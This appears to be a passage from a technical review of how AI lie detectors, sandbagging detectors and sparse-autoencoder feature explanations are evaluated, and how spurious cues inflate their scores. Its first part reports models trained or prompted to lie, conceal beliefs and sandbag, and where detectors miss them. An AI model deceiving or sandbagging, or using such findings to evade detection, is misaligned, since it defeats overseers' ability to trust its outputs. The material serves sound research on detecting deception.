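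Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves. Some of its training questions come with an order such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is yes, so an honest reply disobeys the order and is improbable. They designed the training data to remove the shortcut that the format test checks for, so the probe's perfect score on that test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no characters of this kind. They expect other shortcuts to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, for instance, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the format test and two similar tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 under the shared character prompts.

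### Honest and deceptive text from different models

Honest and deceptive examples can also differ in which model wrote them. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a detector for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The detector used text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) rather than the model's activations. It caught 89% of the sandbagging when the examples came from a mix of models, but 2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%) when the same model wrote both the honest and the deceptive text.

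The detector had learned to recognise models by their writing. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by testing whether it could separate one model's honest text from another's, which it did with high accuracy. This check is easy to run on any deception detector. If a detector can separate two sets of honest examples, at least some of its score on lies may come from something other than lying.

They found a similar fault in a second method, in which a trusted model reviews another model's answers and rates how suspicious they are. Its ratings depended heavily on whether the answers were wrong (absolute correlation 0.66). Wrong answers from a model that is trying its best are negative examples here, and a test set without them would not show that the reviewer was mostly marking errors. A third method, which checks whether a model's behaviour is consistent across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging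 at a false positive rate of 5%. Sandbagging therefore leaves detectable traces, even though the first detector did not find them.

### Perfect aliasing

Sometimes two explanations of what a probe detects fit its training data equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a small game. In the game, the system prompt tells a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should report the number correctly to an ally and give the other number to a rival.

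| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that reads the true number from the activations, and trains it only on conversations with allies because the model is honest there. In the first two rows, the secret number and the required answer are always equal, so the probe may have learned to read either one. Adding more examples of the same kind won't show which.

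The two possibilities give different results when a rival asks, because the required answer is then always the opposite of the truth. Scored against the truth, a probe that reads the secret number perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that reads the required answer perfectly has an AUROC of 0. Any probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1. A researcher who sees a score near 0 for the truth might conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it, when the probe was only reading the required answer.

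This happened with a version of Gemma 2 9B that was rewarded in training for lying to rivals and lied to them every time. The probe trained on allies alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. A probe trained on both groups scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the true number. The comparison is not quite fair, since the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

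Checking a probe on additional honest conversations doesn't help. In a variant with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes had perfect accuracy on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Probes trained on instruction pairs have a related problem. Their label is "the instruction was deceptive", while the researcher wants to know whether the model lied. Let h be the share of replies that are lies under the honest instruction and d the share under the deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree on a share of the replies equal to

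½ × [(1 − h) + d].

A model that always obeys has h = 0 and d = 1, so the labels agree every time and the data can't distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of instructions. If the model lies only 80% of the time when told to, the labels agree on 90% of replies. The useful negatives are the other 10%, in which the model was instructed to deceive but told the truth. When the game produced enough of these for a test, instruction-pair probes had AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080 at separating them from lies told under the same instruction. These are only two results, from different probes, but neither suggests a reliable lie detector.

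*The Truth Was Never Gone* argues only that a score below chance does not prove that the truth is missing from the activations. It does not claim that the same explanation accounts for Natarajan and colleagues' 0.374. The remedy it tests, training on both honest and deceptive contexts, also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

### New kinds of lie

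Better honest examples would correct inflated scores, but they wouldn't make a detector work on every kind of lie. If a detector's score falls when the honest examples get harder and the lies stay the same, the earlier score was inflated. The detector has failed to generalise if its score falls when the lies change and the honest examples were well matched all along.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues found that balancing the classes doesn't fix a failure to generalise. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings that led models to lie, for instance by denying an ability or agreeing with a mistaken user. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the lie types and equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types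 used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help either.

Training a detector on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples is not enough for it to recognize unfamiliar kinds of lies. Detectors transferred best between similar settings. For example, training on false claims of being unable to read ASCII art helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, perhaps because both involve pretending to lack an ability.

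The score of 0.95 may also be inflated. In one of the published chess examples, the honest case opens with a statement that the model is a strong player, while the lying case opens with a threat to delete the model if its rating goes above a limit. A detector could score well on such pairs by labeling every case that contains a threat as a lie, regardless of the model's move. To rule this out, the test would need honest moves made under the same threat.

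Poor negatives are a less likely explanation for Cooney and colleagues' results. They trained 13 models to conceal something. One kind of model treats the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The honest examples came from the same models answering similar questions about things they were not hiding, such as whether they knew the user's age. The table compares how three detectors performed on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie.

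| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The instruction-pair probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is almost no better than guessing. If the scores for lies and for honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which evidently did not suit questions about a model's secrets. A developer could choose a better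 threshold using honest answers to such questions, but even 0.68 is far below 0.85.

The remaining failures have different causes. When a model was prompted rather than trained to hide the user's gender, the instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, no better than chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so it could detect the lie, but something about the training made detection harder.

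Other tests found that a detector's success depends on the type of lie. Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained-in lies, in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, both probes and classifiers based on follow-up questions had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. But on one Liars' Bench set, in which a prompt tells the model to lie outright, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.984. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five linear probes it tested tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

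Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should train a separate probe for each kind of deception they fear. That seems sensible for known threats, but it offers little protection against a kind nobody has thought of. The single probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained did well on all 15 of their characters, which suggests a more general detector is possible. But it had the narrower task of detecting statements that contradict what the model says as a normal assistant, and it wasn't tested on misleading statements that are literally true.

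### When the labels are uncertain

All these scores depend on someone being able to tell which examples are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is often doubtful. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They describe three ways an example can look like strategic deception without being it.

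Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of misleading her. To tell a reflex from intentional deception, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the model adapts to what the other person seems to believe.

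The model may also be playing a part. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

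Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. But Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK characters when asked to stop role-playing. If Gemini does believe it is Qwen in that conversation, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a detector that flags it as deceptive raises a false alarm.

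Researchers may not always be able to tell these three cases apart, because they infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour, and a good liar behaves like someone who believes the lie. This uncertainty affects labelling in practice. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their examples by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure. When a GPT-5 judge reviewed those labels with more information, about 25% changed. For one type of example, in which models defend their own earlier statements, 46% changed.

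Cooney and colleagues checked a part of Liars' Bench that uses questions about dangerous science. It labels a model as lying if the model answers a question correctly in neutral contexts but wrongly when told that the answer will cause harm. A reviewing model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results, and the reviewing model may also have made mistakes. But if a third of the labelled lies were not lies, a perfect detector would appear to miss that third, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.83 even with no false alarms.

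#### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around the problem and find each of them useful but insufficient.

The first approach is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, and a detector for them would also be useful against strategic lies. Von Klinski and colleagues do something similar, taking what the model says when it acts as a normal assistant to be its belief. But this still requires deciding how to treat role-play and whether the belief survives a change of prompt.

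The second is to label examples using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly safe. But any deception the model doesn't spell out ends up among the honest examples, and a detector that only searches for written intentions will score very well. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples whose reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. In their tests, a judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the three detectors in the table, but they warn that their selection favoured the judge.

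A third option is to train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. Training may produce the behaviour without the belief, so researchers still need to check that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues tested for it with tasks where the belief matters but isn't mentioned, such as translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender. Their newer models acted on the gender they had been trained to believe in 78% of these cases. An older model from another group, which had supposedly learned that the user was a woman, treated the user as a man 23% of the time.

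Researchers can also study models that take actions, because an action may contradict what a model says. This gives better evidence of what the model believes than conversation alone, but real episodes have many possible explanations and may include no strategic deception. The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they argue that nobody can show that it does without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test the detector on.

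#### Which honest examples to use

Because labels can be uncertain, it helps to choose negatives that are honest on any reasonable reading. A true answer that the model also gives in a neutral context is a good candidate because it is unlikely to be strategic deception, whatever one thinks about role-play. It is especially useful if the same prompt led to lies on other occasions, since the probe then can't use the prompt as a clue. Answers to questions the model always gets wrong, even when it has no reason to lie, are also useful because they show whether the probe mistakes errors for lies.

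Role-play is harder to label. Levy treated fiction as honest, so flagging it counted as an error. Von Klinski and colleagues treated a flat-earther's claims as lies, because a false claim can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it. Both choices are defensible, but they give opposite labels to similar text, so a detector that passes one test may fail the other. A tester could avoid this conflict by putting role-play in a separate group and reporting how often the detector flags it, without counting those flags as right or wrong.

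Leaving out examples that are hard to label as honest or deceptive makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the examples that most resemble the other class, so the remaining honest examples may be too easy to classify. Lies are also presumably rare in everyday use, so most of the text a deployed probe is run on will be ordinary and honest. The test set should include such text too.

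## Scoring explanations of a model's internal features

Researchers choose what a deception probe is meant to detect when they choose its training labels, but they have to work out what a model's own features respond to after finding them. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. People can't examine that many by hand, so one language model writes a short explanation of each feature and another scores the explanation.

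### How models write and score explanations

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature activates, and how strongly.
2. Choose some texts that activate the feature, often those with the strongest activations, and mark the tokens where it activates. Paulo and colleagues use 40 texts of 32 tokens each.
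3. Show these texts to an explainer model, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description and some new texts to a scorer model, which tries to predict where the feature activates.

There are three common versions of the last step.

| Method | What the scorer sees | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the explanation and a text | how strongly the feature activates on each token |
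| Detection | the explanation and a text | whether the feature activates anywhere in the text |
| Fuzzing | the explanation and a text with some tokens marked | whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature |

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, which scores an explanation by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Detection and fuzzing ask yes-or-no questions, so the usual classifier metrics apply. They also cost less than simulation. With 100 texts per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper of two kinds of simulation.

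Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations of 81 features. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the raters judged how well an explanation fitted particular texts, so an explanation that also fitted thousands of other texts could still have received the highest rating.

### Why broad explanations score well

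The explainer sees only texts that activate the feature, so it has no direct evidence of where the feature stays inactive. If the scoring also uses only activating texts, it will not detect that an explanation is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation is to show people inputs that strongly activate a neuron and ask whether the explanation fits them. They prove that this method measures only recall, so the explanation "anything at all" would score 100%.

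Their pets neuron activates on three of six animal pictures (two dogs and a cat) and is also an example of the opposite mistake. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do either or both.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
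| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision, which exposes "animal", can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU gives the correct explanation the highest score on its own.

Gao and colleagues describe a feature from the OpenAI work on simulation that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activation on every "stop" still gets a high score, because it is right about all the texts that activate the feature. They warn that this problem gets worse with larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific.

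Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most bad explanations are either too broad or too narrow. "Birds" is too broad for a neuron that activates only on flying birds. An explanation is too narrow if it mentions only one of several unrelated things that activate the neuron. The forum post *automating interpretability with agents* describes a manual check of explanations of 50 features, in which 38% of the explanations failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others were wrong or unreadable.

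The choice of texts in step 2 affects which mistake is more likely. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the strongest activations were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed many weaker activations. Explanations based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Testing only on the strongest activations would reveal neither problem.

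### Two sanity tests

A good metric should give a correct explanation a higher score than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They start with a list of correct labels, 1 for each input that fits the explanation and 0 for every other input, and then introduce errors into the list.

- In the missing labels test, each 1 becomes a 0 with probability ½, so the explanation covers about half of what it should.
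- In the extra labels test, every 1 stays and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability m / (n − m), where m is the number of 1s and n is the number of inputs. On average, this doubles the number of inputs that the explanation covers.

A metric succeeds on a neuron if the damage lowers the neuron's average score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated "ideal" neurons that activate exactly when the concept is present. The table gives the success rates for all 18 metrics as percentages.

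| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, ideal | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, ideal | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 100 | no |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60.0 | no |
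| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60.0 | 99.5 | 100 | no |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | no |
| Inverse AUROC | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100 | no |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | no |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | no |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | yes |
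| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | unclear |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | no |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | unclear |

The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of neuron and explanation, measuring how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the concept is present. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. The mean activation difference compares the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the explanation with its average on the rest. WPMI, or weighted pointwise mutual information, scores an explanation higher for fitting the activating inputs and lower for fitting inputs in general. WPMI passes with some settings and fails with others.

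Recall does well in the missing labels test but scores 0% in the extra labels test, because covering more inputs can never lower it. The five metrics that pass both tests are F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Some of these are closely related. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank explanations in the same order, and correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average. Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of cosine similarity because adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change it a lot.

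Most of the failures happen when the neuron rarely activates. Suppose an ideal neuron activates on a share b of the inputs. After the extra labels test, recall is still 1, precision is ½ and the false positive rate is b / (1 − b). Then:

- F1 = 2/3, whatever the value of b;
- balanced accuracy = 1 − b / (2(1 − b)).

Balanced accuracy drops to 0.5 for a neuron that activates on half of the inputs, but it is still 0.94 for one that activates on 10%, and it approaches 1 as the base rate b shrinks. All five metrics that pass depend on the base rate. This dependence was a drawback when comparing detectors on test sets with arbitrary proportions of positives, but it is useful here because how often a feature activates is a property of the feature.

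Balanced accuracy does fall in the extra labels test, but by less than the 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues require for a pass. A metric that fails can still be fairly good at picking out correct explanations. In another experiment, the researchers used neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and scored every neuron against every candidate explanation. They then measured how consistently each metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81, precision and balanced accuracy 0.80 each, recall 0.67 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

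A model is more likely to write "animal" for "dog" than to add unrelated pictures, so random extra labels may not resemble real mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. They describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation appears twice in the table because its result depends on how the evaluator picks the texts. With uniform sampling, it passes the missing labels test on 99.4% of real neurons and the extra labels test on 99.9%. With top-and-random sampling, where half of the texts strongly activate the neuron and the other half are random, these figures fall to 87.8% and 60.3%. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 texts from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones.

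OpenAI's original simulation scores and many later ones use this kind of sample because uniform sampling would require far more texts. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical autoencoder feature activates on less than 0.01% of texts, so a uniform sample of 50 would almost never include one that activates it. Adding texts with strong activations fixes that, but it makes the correlation behave more like recall. In the "stop" example, few of the 25 random texts would contain "stop", so a simulator that predicts activation on every "stop" would make few mistakes on this sample.

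The sampling also makes correlation worse at identifying the right explanation. In the experiment with known neurons, its score drops from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below recall's. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues had earlier found relatively low F1 scores for OpenAI explanations with very high simulation scores.

### One explanation on 100,000 texts

Changing the metric is not enough, as this example shows. Suppose a feature activates on 100 of 100,000 texts, and its explanation fits those 100 and another 100 that don't activate it. The explanation is twice as broad as it should be. The table compares its scores on all the texts with its scores on the usual balanced sample, made up of the 100 activating texts and 100 random inactive ones.

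| Metric | All 100,000 texts | Usual result on the balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When the explanation is scored on all the texts, balanced accuracy is nearly perfect because the explanation is wrong about only 100 of the 99,900 inactive texts, but F1 shows the problem. A sample of 100 random inactive texts, however, contains an average of only 0.1 texts that the explanation wrongly covers. About nine in ten such samples contain none, and on those every metric gives a perfect score, even F1, which passed both sanity tests.

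Correcting for the base rate afterwards doesn't help much. If an explanation makes no mistakes on 100 inactive texts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. For a feature that activates on 0.1% of texts, the explanation's precision could then be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 random inactive texts to have a 95% chance of including even one false positive.

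Starting from the explanation is much more efficient. If the evaluator picks 100 of the 200 texts that fit it, about 50 of them will not activate the feature. Finding those 200 texts is difficult, because a model would have to compare the explanation with every text in the collection. Gao and colleagues call this extremely expensive when GPT-4 does the simulating. They instead used short word patterns with wildcards as explanations, which take much less computation to check but can't express most of what a sentence can. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was accurate but too narrow.

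Evaluators can also have a model write new texts that fit the explanation, then check whether they activate the feature. Huang and colleagues measured precision this way, measured recall on existing texts, and combined the two into F1. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated and existing texts because generated texts alone are misleading. Evaluators often treat all the existing texts as not fitting the explanation, although some do fit it. Positive labels are then missing, as in the missing labels test, and the metrics evaluators usually choose don't fall when labels are missing, so explanations that are too narrow score well.

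### Harder inactive texts

Detection scoring was partly a response to these problems. Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier and test it on 100 activating and 100 inactive texts per feature. The activating texts come in equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The method measures recall better and catches explanations that fit almost everything. But it would usually miss the mistake in the 100,000-text example, where 100 random inactive texts were too few. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive texts needs more work.

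A single feature's detection score can also depend heavily on which texts are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their consistency coefficient is 1 if each feature always gets the same score and about 0 if the differences between features don't persist. When they reworded the explanations, detection had a consistency of 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another. When they drew different activating texts from the same collection, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. Fuzzing had low consistency even with reworded explanations, at 0.24 and 0.27.

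The average score over all features stayed fairly stable, so the problem is easy to miss. But the ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A low coefficient can also mean that the features differ little in how well their explanations fit, which would be less worrying. In either case, a researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from one run is unlikely to find the same ones in the next.

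Harder inactive texts make overly broad explanations easier to catch. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, and report that these are better at proving explanations wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses inactive texts that activate a similar feature, meaning one whose direction inside the model is close to the tested feature's. For a "don't stop" feature, these might include texts that activate a general "stop" feature.

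The paper tested explanations of 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations, and a Mistral model scored them. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of inactive text.

| Model | Random inactive texts | Texts that activate a similar feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
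| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The average score over the eight models falls from 0.79 with random texts to 0.68 with the harder texts. With random texts, Gemma-2-9B has the best score and GPT-2 the second worst, but with the harder texts they are level. When Mistral writes the explanations and Qwen scores them, the average falls from 0.76 to 0.68.

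Harder texts can also change the apparent size of an improvement. The paper's main proposal is to remove one dominant direction from a model's activations before training the autoencoder. For the five models where explanations improved most clearly, the paper examined the 100 features with the largest effect on each model's predictions. With Mistral as the explainer and random inactive texts, the change raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11. With the harder texts, the gain disappeared in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, shrank in two of the Pythia models and held up only in Pythia-1.4B. With Qwen as the explainer, all five models still improved on the harder texts. The proposal probably does help, but testing with random texts alone would have missed the weaker results with Mistral.

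A low score on these harder texts doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. The autoencoders in this study keep only the 64 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. A feature can therefore count as inactive on a text that fits it well because other features were stronger, which no short description could predict.

### Explanations that fit many features

Even an accurate explanation may not tell a reader which feature it describes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. A reader who knew a feature's label would still have to choose among the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates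 to identify it.

These figures probably overstate the problem for features in general. Many of the labels concern grammar, such as singular and plural nouns and verbs, so the features are more alike than randomly selected features would be. They also come from different layers of two models, and several layers may well contain a feature for plural nouns. If so, each repeated label is correct.

Still, ordinary detection scoring can't show whether an explanation separates a feature from its neighbours, because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which works as follows:

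1. For a feature f, find the k other features that activate on the most similar sets of texts.
2. For each of these neighbours g, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
3. Give a judge the explanation of f and ask how likely the feature is to activate on each text.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f.

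This score is the average of the AUROCs computed separately against each neighbour. An explanation that fits f and its neighbours equally well should score about 0.5. The explanation "stop" would score poorly for the "don't stop" feature if one of the neighbours activated on other uses of the word.

McCann suggests 8 neighbours with 4 pairs each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. That figure depends on what counts as a detection score. The 32 pairs need 64 judgments, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature for detection, although a scorer can judge several texts in one query. More seriously, McCann has not tried discrimination scoring with an actual judge, so nobody knows how well it works in practice. Discrimination scoring also tests only texts that activate a neighbour. An explanation could separate f from all eight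 neighbours and still fit thousands of texts that activate none of them, so McCann recommends using detection as well.

McCann's alternative is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This needs no extra judgments, but it would cut the score of every "plural nouns" feature by a factor of 101, even when the label is exactly right. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

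### Scoring without the explanation

All these methods assume that the scorer cannot tell activating texts from inactive ones without the explanation. Chen tested this assumption on fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of features. The data covered 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features and 1,001 scoring runs by language models.

Neuronpedia had cut each text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating texts. Fuzzing marks the tokens that activate the feature, which nearly always include the ninth. In the inactive texts, the software marks random positions, but it resets the random number generator each time, so the same positions recur and almost never include the ninth token. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with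 0.838 for the language models that read the explanation. Counting the marks works nearly as well (0.969), because inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts have 1.9.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the positions in the inactive texts were actually random each time, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is still above the language models' scores. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions. Chen found a similar problem in the current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software. Delphi marks the same position in every inactive text but marks that position in only 4.3% of activating texts, and a rule based on it scores 0.978.

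A related weakness of top-and-random samples is that a method can get a fairly good simulation score just by knowing which texts have the strongest activations, without predicting which tokens activate the feature. In OpenAI's published simulation data, the five texts with the strongest activations always come first. A rule that predicts activation throughout those five and nowhere else has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule.

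There is little evidence that language models exploited the ninth-token cue. Each scorer had only 16 items on which the cue pointed to the wrong answer, and nearly always answered them correctly. The scorers were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, which could mean that they used the number of marks or just that those features were easier. When Chen trained a small model on the Neuronpedia texts, which gave it the chance to learn such cues, it scored 83% as high without an explanation as with one.

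Chen also cut new 64-token texts at random offsets, so that the position of the peak was no longer a cue. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had an average simulation score of 0.478 on the old texts and 0.331 on the new ones, with lower scores for 44 of 49 features. The new texts were also longer, and the feature was inactive in more of them, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen therefore found no proof that the cue had distorted the ranking, though one scorer and 49 features are not enough to rule it out.

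Chen recommends cutting texts at random offsets and drawing the marks on inactive texts from the same distribution as the marks on activating texts, although the second step has not been tested. Every score should also be reported with the best score a rule can get without the explanation. A simple check is to give the scorer explanations of other features. On the new texts, this cut Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013, so nearly all of the original score depended on having the right explanation.

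## Models that lean towards yes or no when they answer or judge

Language models answer many yes-or-no questions in safety research. For example, a scorer predicts whether a feature will activate on a text, and a judge decides whether a reply is harmful. If a model favours one answer whatever the question, its scores will partly reflect that preference.

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, possibly because they don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gives the example that "Is the weather good?" can get different answers from "Is the weather good or bad?", and cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is about 10%.

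### How a lean changes a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, saying yes to a share g of those. Its accuracy is then

- k + (1 − k) × g on questions whose correct answer is yes;
- k + (1 − k) × (1 − g) on questions whose correct answer is no.

The table shows three models that each know 60% of the answers.

| Share of guesses that are yes | Accuracy when yes is correct | Accuracy when no is correct | Average of the two |
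|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 64% | 96% | 80% |

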